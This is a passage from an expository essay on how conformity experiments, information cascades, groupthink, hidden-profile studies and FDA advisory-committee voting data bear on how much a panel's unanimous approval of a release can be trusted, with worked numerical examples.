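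The students yielded more when they were less certain. Face to face, they averaged 3.0 errors out of 12 with the lines in view and 4.1 from memory. Across all conditions, with or without a prize, students who began with the memory rounds averaged 5.7 errors in total, compared with 4.1 for those who began with the lines in view. Yielding on the harder memory rounds may have made it easier to yield on the easier rounds that followed.

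### Later replications

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task in 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. Error rates averaged 29 per cent and ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across experiments. In the strictest replications, the average was 25 per cent. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual. Concealing the participant's answer from the majority made no significant difference, but only 14 of the experiments did this. Private answers therefore probably reduce conformity, but it is uncertain by how much.

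More recently, Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 students and analysed the answers of 202. Each student sat with five people who gave the same wrong answer in six rounds out of ten. Students who earned nothing for correct answers were wrong in 33 per cent of those rounds, compared with 25 per cent for a group who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Conformity also depended on how difficult the comparison was. Among the students not paid for correct answers, 10 per cent followed the group in one round and 47 per cent in another.

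Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five political questions, with the rest of the group answering either yes or no. When the others said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of the students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the others said no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This figure measures something different from the error rate for lines, with which Franzen and Mader compare it. It is the gap between students whom the group pushed towards yes and students whom it pushed towards no, and no students answered without pressure. If the group had equal influence in both directions, it moved opinions by about 19 points each way.

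The political result is still more relevant to many releases, because whether a remaining risk is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion. A reviewer who changes her answer to such a question is harder to prove wrong than someone who misjudges a line.

People usually exchange reasons before they give an opinion, but most experiments that followed Asch's left this out. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) had participants discuss a local political issue. Franzen and Mader report that 38 per cent changed their opinion after a 30-to-45-minute face-to-face group discussion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only read information against their view. With just 58 participants, the experiment gives a rough estimate at best. It also does not show how much of the change came from good arguments and how much from pressure.

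### Copying in the urn game

Economists have tested copying in a setting where approval matters less. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) paid participants for correct guesses in the urn game described earlier. Each person privately saw one ball, then announced which colour she thought was more common.

Information cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early guesses made a cascade rational. Because two in three balls are the majority colour, two correct opening draws are four times as likely as two misleading ones. If everyone reasons correctly, and undecided people go by their own ball, one cascade in five should settle on the wrong colour.

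Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades. They added a version that rewarded people for conforming, to imitate proceedings where people have an incentive to agree in their reports. That version is closer to a panel whose members expect approval for agreeing.

Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and found that participants copied others less often than they should have. He used the data to estimate which choice was better in each situation, rather than assuming that earlier participants had reasoned correctly. When the better choice was to follow others against one's own evidence, participants earned on average 53 per cent of what they could have earned, little more than they would have made by guessing. The average participant went against her own evidence only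 if the odds were more than 2 to 1 that it was wrong, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so.

On the panel of five, this reluctance would work like a stricter standard of approval. If reviewers needed odds of 2 to 1 before setting aside a fault they had found, the cascade would start with the third reviewer instead of the second, and five approvals would have a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 3.

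People also differ in how readily they copy, so later approvals in a real herd can still carry some information. Suppose, in the model where each finding is right 70 per cent of the time, that undecided reviewers go by their own findings and that, from the third reviewer on, half of those whose findings contradict the earlier approvals refuse to approve. Each of these later reviewers approves with probability 0.85 if the release is sound and 0.65 if it is flawed, so each approval multiplies the ratio by about 1.3. Five approvals then give a ratio of about 12, compared with 3.05 in the simple model and 69 for five independent assessments.

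Participants who trust their own evidence too much lose money, but their choices inform everyone who decides after them, as with the revealers described earlier. On a panel with a veto rule, the same habit would also block more releases that are sound.

These results are reassuring only about copying others for the information in their choices. In the urn game, participants know exactly how reliable everyone's evidence is and have little reason to fear disagreeing. A reviewer who expects colleagues to resent her for refusing may sign at odds of 1.7 to 1, or worse. An outsider who sees five approvals cannot tell whether the reviewers were as stubborn as Weizsäcker's participants or as compliant as some of Asch's.

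It would help to know what each reviewer believed. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices and gave them evidence that varied continuously in strength. This design can distinguish a cascade from a herd whose members might still have dissented on stronger evidence. An organisation could similarly ask its reviewers, before they sign, what finding would make them refuse.

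### Estimates that move closer together

Reviewers often estimate quantities, such as a failure rate, before they reach a verdict. Jan Lorenz and colleagues, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions and let them revise their answers several times. Some students saw the others' estimates between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

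Suppose five reviewers estimate that a product will fail 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 times in every thousand uses, and each approves if her estimate is below 7. Four of them approve. If they hear each other's figures and each moves halfway to the average of 4, the estimates become 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.5, and all five approve, although the average is still 4 and nobody has learned anything new about the product. A true rate of 8 would be within the range of the original estimates but outside the range of the revised ones.

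Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) that influence can make a group's average more accurate. In their experiment, people saw their neighbours' estimates in a network. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average improved because people with more accurate estimates tended to revise them less. In the example, if the reviewer who said 9 keeps her estimate while the others move halfway to 4, the average rises to 4.5, which is closer to the true rate of 8.

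When one person was at the centre of the network, the others moved towards that person's estimate, which could make the group more or less accurate. If the five reviewers all move halfway towards a lead reviewer's estimate, their average falls from 4 to 2.5 if the lead says 1, and rises to 6.5 if the lead says 9.

Estimates converged in both experiments, but the effect on the average differed. A panel may therefore benefit from letting its members compare figures on equal terms, but an outsider should not take the narrow spread of the final estimates as a sign of precision. The estimates each reviewer recorded before the exchange would be a better guide to how uncertain the panel was.

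### Strangers in a laboratory and colleagues at work

A reviewer may yield to her colleagues more often than Asch's participants yielded to the group, and with better reason. Her evidence is usually less clear than what they saw with their own eyes, and her colleagues are usually honest and sometimes better informed, whereas the people contradicting Asch's participants were lying.

The evidence that people conform more among colleagues than among strangers is weak. At one of Asch's three colleges, students often knew members of the group and were sometimes their friends. These students were wrong 33 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 39 per cent at the other two colleges, and the differences were not statistically significant. Bond and Smith found little difference in conformity between majorities of friends and of strangers. However, participants in American experiments conformed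 less to people they saw as outsiders, which gives some reason to include reviewers from outside the team.

Higher stakes do not reliably make people more independent. Franzen and Mader cite an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two people who gave wrong answers. A possible $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. People who are unsure have more reason to rely on others when they badly want to be right. Franzen and Mader note that the evidence on payment is inconsistent, and some of the experiments were very small.

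Time may matter as well. Asch's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and when he tripled the number of rounds in which the majority answered wrongly, the error rate stayed at about 38 per cent. But the extra rounds only let participants answer again, whereas a reviewer with several weeks can rerun a test, ask a colleague for reasons or find an ally in private.

None of these experiments put participants' jobs or promotions at risk, or made them answerable for an accident. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) ran a cascade experiment with financial market professionals, who brought working expertise but still didn't face the consequences of dissent at work. Fear for a career could push error rates well above Asch's, while fear of responsibility for a disaster could push them below. The comparisons between conditions are therefore a better guide to a release panel than the error rates. Like the participants,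 a reviewer will probably find it easier to object after a colleague has objected, or after writing down her own verdict.

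## Tests of groupthink and of how groups share information

The psychologist Irving Janis studied joint decisions, which Asch's line-judging experiments did not involve. He wanted to know why experienced colleagues with a great deal at stake could agree on a disastrous plan. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he compared four American failures with two successes. The failures were leaving Pearl Harbor open to attack in 1941, crossing into North Korea in 1950, landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 and escalating the Vietnam War. The successes were the Marshall Plan for Europe's recovery and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added a fifth failure, the Watergate cover-up.

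### Janis's theory

In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) lay out groupthink theory as a causal chain. Certain conditions lead a group to seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms, then seven defects in the decision, and finally a low chance of success.

The chain begins with a cohesive group, one whose members feel strongly attached to it. Janis held that groupthink could not occur without cohesion, but that cohesion alone was not enough. Two other kinds of condition make it more likely:

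- **Structural faults.** The group has little contact with outsiders, no tradition of impartial leadership and no rules requiring methodical procedures, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs.
- **A provocative situation.** The group faces an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Its members may also have lost confidence because of recent failures, a task that seems too difficult, or the lack of any morally acceptable option.

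The eight symptoms are:

1. Members think the group invulnerable.
2. They believe in its inherent morality.
3. Together they explain away warnings.
4. They hold stereotyped views of opponents.
5. They put pressure on anyone who dissents.
6. They censor their own doubts.
7. They have an illusion of unanimity, because they take silence for agreement.
8. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the others.

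Janis predicted that a group with these symptoms would consider too few options and too few objectives. It would not re-examine the option it preferred or reconsider those it had rejected. It would search poorly for information, interpret what it found selectively and make no contingency plans. In 1989 he added that a diagnosis of groupthink required practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions and these defects.

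A release panel in this state would approve releases almost automatically. Some members might have no doubts to censor, because a mindguard had kept the bad news from them.

### The Abilene paradox

In *The Abilene Paradox* (1974), the management scholar Jerry Harvey described four family members in Coleman, Texas, who drove about 50 miles through the heat to have dinner in Abilene. Afterwards they discovered that none of them had wanted to go. The father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the others might be bored, and each of the others had gone along to please the rest.

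In an Abilene paradox, members misjudge each other's wishes but keep their own opinions, whereas in groupthink, as Janis mainly described it, they come to believe in the group's plan. An anonymous poll of a release panel would therefore reveal private objections if the panel were in an Abilene paradox, but would find only sincere approvals if it were suffering from groupthink.

Vincent Bagire's *Pretended Agreement in Decision Making* (2010) describes a possible real case at Makerere University Business School in Uganda. In 2006, a meeting of the staff association voted to support a lawsuit against a government ministry, with every member contributing to the costs. Bagire interviewed 68 employees and found that most had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought others strongly supported it. But people may disown a decision once it becomes unpopular, so such interviews cannot prove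 what they thought during the meeting.

In an online experiment with more than 600 participants, Flores, Mannahan and Sohn (2023) found that people who cared more about how their actions affected others were more likely to end up in an Abilene paradox, especially if they were not the first to speak. Considerate reviewers may therefore be more likely to sign off on a release that none of them wants.

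The distinction from groupthink is less clear in practice. Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases in 1989 and concluded that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members had agreed in public without being convinced in private, according to Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

### Experiments on cohesion and leadership

Matie Flowers (1977) tested the theory by having teams of students play school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. In some teams the members knew each other, and in others they were strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision, and others to encourage open discussion. Each member had some information that the others lacked.

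Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and mentioned more of the available facts. Whether members knew each other made no difference, and Flowers suggested that groupthink theory might need to drop cohesion as a critical variable. But the experiment did not measure how good the decisions were, so it is evidence only that pressing for agreement narrows the discussion.

Other experimenters tried to create cohesion by telling members they were compatible, offering a reward to the best group or using groups that had already worked together. Few found the effects Janis predicted, and some found the opposite. In Carrie Leana's experiment (1985), members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. A reviewer may find it easier to disagree with colleagues if she knows they will still like her afterwards.

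In *Groupthink*, Callaway and Esser (1984) varied both cohesion and decision procedures and at first found no significant effects. When they regrouped the teams by how cohesive members said they felt, highly cohesive teams without adequate procedures disagreed least and made the worst decisions. This fits the theory, but regrouping the data after a null result makes a chance finding more likely. Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. They did find signs that cohesion could harm decisions in large groups when it came from personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

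The results for leadership are more consistent. *Testing the groupthink model* describes an experiment in which groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than other groups. Choosing members predisposed to conform did not have the predicted effect. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to accept the leader's solution, but their members expressed less private agreement with it. An outsider who judged by their acceptance would have overestimated how many members privately agreed with the leader.

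Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori (1993) found that groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that decided by majority. They were studying how groups become trapped in a failing course of action, so the result is most relevant to a panel that has approved earlier stages of the same project. Members of such a panel may find it hard to admit they were wrong, and if reversing course also requires unanimity, any one of them can block it.

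### Tests on historical decisions

Janis's theory is about decisions that matter, and laboratory groups have little at stake, so Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) studied historical cases instead. They used the seven cases Janis had analysed and three more he had suggested as candidates. For each case, they used published accounts to sort a standard set of statements about the group by how well each one described it, a technique called a Q-sort. They then compared the group's profile with those of an ideal groupthink group, an ideal careful group and several others.

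The five failures Janis studied resembled groupthink, and the two successes resembled careful decision-making. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also resembled groupthink. The American missions to rescue the crew of the ship Mayaguez and the hostages in Iran did not. The mission in Iran failed, so a small group of advisers can make a disastrous decision without groupthink.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly the steps in Janis's chain were linked. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to the search for agreement, the search for agreement to the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms to defects in the decision. Cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked to the search for agreement.

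Ten cases are too few to establish a causal chain, and the historians who described them knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who hear of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad too. This bias could make failures look more like groupthink than they were. It would less easily explain why leadership and procedures mattered more than cohesion, since the same historians described all three.

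McCauley's reanalysis supports the same conclusion. All eight decisions he examined involved cohesive groups, including two that he classed as free of groupthink, so cohesion could not explain the difference between those two and the other six. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) looked for the causes of poor information-processing in 19 Cold War crises. It identified five key conditions, which included a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures but did not include cohesion.

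Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead (1992) studied the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. They found most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but none of the symptoms or defects, and attributed their absence mainly to the jury's methodical procedures. Members of a close group under pressure can apparently still examine the evidence before they agree.

The table brings together the evidence in Esser's review and in Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*.

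| Proposed cause and effect | Laboratory experiments | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion leads to groupthink | Two found no effect, one found the opposite, four gave weak or mixed support | Little or no support |
| A leader who promotes a solution leads to groupthink | Four in support, one mixed | Support |
| Lack of methodical procedures leads to groupthink | Three in support, one with no effect | Support |
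| Isolation from outsiders leads to groupthink | One, with mixed results | Some support |
| Threat leads to groupthink | Mostly no effect | Little or no support |
| Groupthink leads to worse decisions | Few experiments found this | A poor process went with worse outcomes in 19 crises |

### Critics and defenders

Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full groupthink theory. No study had tested all of it, and none had produced results that were all consistent with it. Their main objection was that most of the support came from investigators searching failures for symptoms of groupthink, without checking how often the same symptoms occur in groups that decide well.

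Pressure on dissenters is evidence of a bad decision only if it is more common in groups that decide badly than in groups that decide well. Suppose 90 per cent of groups that made a bad decision had put pressure on dissenters, and 80 per cent of groups that made a good decision had done so too. The likelihood ratio would be 90/80, so finding such pressure would raise the odds of a bad decision by only an eighth. Growing agreement is particularly hard to interpret, because any group that reaches a decision has to converge on it. Aldag and Fuller made this point about a study of the Challenger launch decision that treated convergence as evidence of groupthink.

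They also thought the leadership result was partly true by definition. A group whose leader discourages open discussion of the options will naturally discuss fewer of them. The experiments are more informative when they measure something less closely related to the instructions, such as members' private agreement.

Esser replied that groupthink could be a syndrome, which observers identify by its overall pattern rather than by every symptom. Some symptoms may not apply to a given decision, since a group with no opponents, for example, has nobody to stereotype. He also thought studies might have failed to find an effect of cohesion because they measured it poorly. Marlene Turner and colleagues had argued that most experiments made members like each other without making them see themselves as a group. Existing questionnaires for the symptoms were unreliable too, so Esser thought it was too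 early to accept or discard the theory.

These replies protect the theory from some of the negative results, but they also make it harder to test. If any large enough selection of symptoms counts as groupthink, an investigator can find it in almost any failure. Janis's stricter rule of 1989 should have prevented this. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years and found it ironic that the theory was so widely accepted on so little evidence. Some of the papers they introduced used that evidence to argue for rejecting the theory, and others used it to argue for revising or reviving it.

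Someone judging a release can most safely use this research to ask how the panel worked. Whether its head announced a preference before the discussion matters more than whether the reviewers are friends.

### Denial that spreads

In *Groupthink*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) proposes a different explanation, in which nobody has to pressure anyone. He models colleagues on a joint project who all receive the same news about it. Each can face bad news or deny it, by ignoring it or explaining it away. Denial feels better while they wait for the outcome, but it leads them to continue a project they should abandon.

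Suppose five colleagues share equally in the results of a product. If they all push ahead, each gains 1 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad. If only some push ahead, the gains and losses shrink in proportion. Pushing ahead also takes effort, which counts as a loss of 0.1 for the person who does it. The news is good four times in five. Each colleague also feels hope or dread worth a quarter of the gain or loss she expects.

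When bad news arrives, the best response for one of them, Mia, depends on what the other four do.

| | Mia faces the news | Mia denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The others face it | 0 | −0.05 |
| The others deny it | −1.00 | −0.95 |

If the others face the news, they stop, and Mia loses nothing by stopping too. If she denied it, she would gain 0.25 from hope but lose 0.3, made up of 0.1 through effort and 0.2 through her own contribution to the damage. She therefore faces the news.

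If the others deny the news, they push ahead and leave her 0.8 worse off whatever she does. Facing the truth would add 0.2 of dread. Denying it would add 0.1 of effort and another 0.2 of damage, but she would feel 0.15 of hope instead of dread. Her hope is smaller than before because she knows she would have told herself the news was good in any case, so she is only 80 per cent sure that it was. She is now slightly better off in denial, and so is each of the others. All five end up at −0.95, when together they could have had 0.

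Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. A person working alone on the same product would accept the bad news, because the harm from denial would far outweigh the comfort of hope. In the group, her colleagues' denial makes the truth more painful without giving her any way to change it.

Both group realism and group denial can sustain themselves if

(1 − q) × (G + L) < (1 − α) × L

where q is the probability of good news, G the gain from a good project, L the loss from a bad one, and 1 − α the share of each person's result that depends on her colleagues. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side 0.8. The weight that people give to hope and dread must also lie in a middle range, here between about 0.21 and 0.30. If it is lower, denial gives too little comfort to be worth its cost. If it is higher, people prefer denial even when everyone else is realistic.

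The realistic group pushes ahead only after good news, so an outsider can infer from its approval that the news was good. The group in denial pushes ahead after any news, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same five people with the same evidence could settle into either pattern.

The model leads to several predictions that Janis's theory does not make:

- **Denial spreads only when it harms colleagues.** If a project is worth continuing even after bad news, one person's excessive optimism helps the others. Their prospects are then less grim, and they find it easier to face the truth. Bénabou uses this difference to separate useful group morale from groupthink.
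- **Shared stakes matter more than friendship.** Denial is most likely when people's fortunes depend heavily on each other's actions and they cannot easily leave. This could help to explain why experiments with friends and strangers found so little, since neither had much to lose.
- **Beliefs spread downwards.** Managers' decisions affect their staff more than the reverse, so employees tend to adopt their managers' realism or denial, even if no manager demands it.
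- **Worse news can increase denial.** Very bad news may shock a group into realism. But if members' fates are closely linked, it can instead push a group that was realistic into denial.

The model also differs from an information cascade, because everyone has the same information from the start and Mia learns nothing about the product by watching her colleagues.

The evidence for the individual motives in the model is better than the evidence that they spread through a group. Bénabou cited experiments in which people responded less to bad news about their own intelligence or looks than to good news. Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely than lawyers or analysts in other fields to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. The managers had apparently come to believe in the market their jobs depended on. But the finding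 does not show that they got this belief from each other, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm or market.

### Hidden profiles

A panel can also agree on the wrong answer even when nobody yields to pressure, keeps quiet about a disagreement or denies bad news. This can happen when the task has a hidden profile, meaning members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

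In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the same information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's merits, fewer than a quarter did.

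The same thing could happen on a release panel. Suppose all five reviewers know three facts in favour of a release, such as good results in three standard tests. Each also knows one fact against it that nobody else knows. For instance, an engineer has seen a part overheat, and a lawyer has read an unusual complaint. Each favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 3, each unfavourable fact has a ratio of one third, and the odds that the release is sound start at 4 to 1, as before.

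| | Facts in favour | Facts against | Odds that the release is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each reviewer knows | 3 | 1 | 36 to 1 |
| What the panel knows altogether | 3 | 5 | 4 to 9 |

Each reviewer has good reason to approve, yet the release is more likely flawed than sound. Discussion may not correct the mistake, because facts that everybody knows are more likely to come up. If each of five reviewers independently mentions any given fact she knows with probability 0.3, a fact that all five know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

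Suppose each reviewer requires odds of at least 3 to 1. She will then refuse only if she knows of four unfavourable facts, so at least three of the five must come up in the discussion, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. In the other 84 per cent of cases, the panel still approves the release unanimously after discussing it. Even if every reviewer were twice as likely to mention what she knows, the panel would approve unanimously about 32 per cent of the time.

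These reviewers form their views separately and honestly, and all five would also approve in a secret ballot. Before the discussion, each would have approved the release whether the fact only she knew was good or bad, because the three shared facts outweigh it. An outsider therefore can't learn anything about that fact from her signature. The five signatures reflect only what everybody knew, just as if all five reviewers had followed the same test report.

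*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the information that every member had than of the information that only one member had, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. Groups made better decisions when they mentioned more of the information that only one member had. How much of this information they mentioned mattered more than its share of the discussion.

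People may discount a fact even after someone mentions it, because they also tend to judge new information by whether it fits the choice they already prefer. Experiments that compared individuals with real groups suggest that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile for this reason, even if they exchanged all the relevant information. Repetition may add to the problem. Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) found that people were more likely to switch from a worse choice to a better one when nobody repeated the shared information. So a reviewer who hears the three good test results several times may give them too much weight against a single report of overheating.

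Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the unshared facts would reverse the decision, but nobody knows how often unshared facts would reverse a real release decision. If the facts that only one reviewer knows are mostly favourable, failing to share them does no harm. The risk is probably greatest when an organisation chooses reviewers for their different expertise, because each is then likely to know something the others do not. A leader who presses for agreement adds to the risk, since Flowers's teams mentioned fewer facts under such leaders.

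## What field data on expert panels show

Most of the experiments on conformity and hidden profiles used students, who had little at stake. Doctors, scientists, central bankers and judges make decisions that matter, and many of their committees leave public records. But outsiders rarely know what each member thought before the meeting, and often nobody can establish which decisions were right.

### Drug committees that stopped voting in turn

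The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice when the evidence on a new medicine is hard to judge. A committee normally has 11 regular members, and specialists sometimes join for one meeting. The committee hears from the FDA and the manufacturer, discusses the product in public and votes on questions such as whether it is safe. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

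Until July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one at a time, in seating order, and could give their reasons as they voted. Since then they have all voted at once, first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards. The FDA made the change to stop early votes from influencing later ones.

*Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) counts unanimous votes on six committees shortly before the change and cites an earlier count by Diana Zuckerman. Two larger studies, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, also cover the years after the change. The second examines 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices.

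| Study | Votes | Unanimous when voting in turn | Unanimous when voting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman | 50, from 1998 to 2005 | 54% | |
| Urfalino and Costa | 38, from 2005 to 2007 | 45% | |
| Newham and Midjord | 813, from 1996 to 2014 | 48% | 29% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1,091, from 1999 to 2016 | 45% | 26% |

Unanimity fell by 19 percentage points in both of the larger studies. The fall in the 563 meetings was about 12 points after adjustment for product type, committee membership and question wording.

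Urfalino and Costa inferred from the rarity of sharply divided votes that most unanimous votes came from experts who really agreed. They could not test this directly because they had only 38 votes, all from before the change. The later figures partly support them, since unanimous votes were still about three fifths as common after members could no longer hear each other's votes. But sincere agreement can still have a common cause, because all the members receive the same briefing documents and hear the same presentations.

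The change also affected what a vote could express. Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, argue that people have underestimated the effect of abolishing oral votes. A member who voted aloud could attach conditions when voting yes. Some of the earlier unanimity may therefore have come from members who gave the same answer but meant different things.

### How many votes followed earlier ones

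Herding would make unanimity more common when people vote in turn, but so would a run of easy cases. To separate the two, Newham and Midjord built a model in which every member has some private evidence about the drug and some members also take account of the votes they have heard. They used votes from after 2007, when members could not follow each other, to estimate how accurate and how cautious members are. They then used the order of yes and no votes before 2007 to estimate how many members followed earlier votes.

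Newham and Midjord estimate that 48 per cent of members were willing to take earlier votes into account. About 9 per cent of votes in the old system were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way had she not heard her colleagues. Each question drew about 13 votes, so this is little more than one herd vote per question, but a single changed vote can make a divided committee unanimous. In one of their simulations, 8 per cent of votes are herd votes, and committees are unanimous 43 per cent of the time when members vote in turn and 29 per cent when they vote at the same time.

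Suppose the panel of five reviewers signs in turn and has followers in the same proportion. The first reviewer relies on her own examination, and each later one follows the earlier approvals with probability 0.48 and otherwise relies on her own examination. Five approvals then have a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with 243 if nobody follows and 3 if every later reviewer does.

Temporary members followed more readily than regular ones (55 per cent against 38 per cent). An outsider invited to join a single review may therefore not give an independent opinion, particularly if they hear everyone else's verdict first.

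These estimates depend on a model that leaves out the discussion before the vote, which takes up much of the meeting. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of the FDA's panel on circulatory devices, suggests that the discussion matters. In meetings from 1997 to 2005 that ended in a split vote, members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If late voters had joined the majority, the minority would have been mainly early voters. Early speakers may instead have persuaded most of the panel during the discussion, which simultaneous voting does not prevent. However, the study covers only one panel and excludes unanimous votes, where successful herding is most likely to appear.

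### Changes in the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a different explanation for the fall in unanimity. A member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes before she votes can wait and learn from them. If everyone votes at once, she has more reason to ask her colleagues beforehand what they know.

The transcripts fit this account. After 2007, the share of questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent, and members divided the speaking time more equally. The discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, according to software that measures how much the words used in a meeting differ in meaning. Simultaneous voting may therefore help a committee with a hidden profile.

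About half of the fall in unanimity was associated with this broader discussion, and the remaining half was not statistically significant. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* concludes that herding is at best an incomplete explanation. That is reasonable, but the estimate of the remaining effect is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or as large as the whole fall. A wider range of words also doesn't necessarily mean that members shared more facts. A drug that is hard to evaluate could lead to both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote.

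In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) studied FDA committees from 2007 to 2020 using a model in which members have no private evidence. Members all learn from the public answers of FDA staff and manufacturers, and differ only in their starting beliefs and in how bad they consider each kind of mistake. Ten approvals would then be ten responses to the same evidence, whereas ten simultaneous approvals in Newham and Midjord's model reflect ten separate pieces of evidence. Deciding which model is closer to the truth would require knowing what members had learned outside the meeting.

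Canen and Iaryczower estimate that cutting the discussion short would usually make the committees' advice much less accurate. They also estimate that seven of the 15 committees would give the right recommendation more than 80 per cent of the time, and four less than half the time. These percentages come from the model, not from a count of drugs that later proved good or bad.

### Later safety problems

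The study of 563 meetings followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. It counted how many later left the market because they were unsafe or ineffective, and how many received new or stronger boxed warnings, the most serious warnings that the FDA requires on a drug's label.

| Problem after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
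| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (9%) | 5 of 145 (3%) |
| First boxed warning, for a drug approved without one | 14 of 43 (33%) | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, for a drug approved with one | 6 of 27 (22%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |

The committees recommended 67 per cent of drugs before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they had not simply become stricter. But safety problems had had less time to emerge in drugs approved later. After adjustment for this and for differences between meetings, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant, and the estimate for stronger warnings was an increase. Every committee changed its voting at the same time, so there was no control group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period, which could also have improved the advice.

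Even if simultaneous voting did improve the advice, this comparison doesn't show whether drugs with unanimous support turned out safer than drugs with a split vote. The FDA followed 97 per cent of unanimous recommendations and 82 per cent of majority ones, so it seems to find unanimity more persuasive. But evidence clear enough to convince a whole committee would probably have convinced the FDA's own staff too.

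The safety data are too sparse to show whether drugs with unanimous support are less likely to leave the market, because only 11 of the 215 drugs did. If unanimous support halved that risk and half of the drugs had it, researchers would need about 1,300 drugs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

### Two committees for the same paper

An organisation could give the same product to two separate panels to learn how much the verdict depends on who reviews it. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this with research papers in 2014 and 2021. Its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees, each with several reviewers and a more senior "area chair" who oversaw them.

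*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees in the first experiment disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees in the second disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

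The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. In 2021, a committee accepted 49 per cent of the papers that its counterpart had accepted and 15 per cent of those that its counterpart had rejected. A paper was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to be accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it. If each paper has its own chance of acceptance, and these chances follow a beta distribution, four more committees would all accept only about one in six of the papers that one committee had accepted. Five independent panels would rarely all approve work of this kind.

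For 24 papers, one committee unanimously favored acceptance and the other unanimously favored rejection. If each paper had one correct verdict, half of those 48 unanimous verdicts were wrong.

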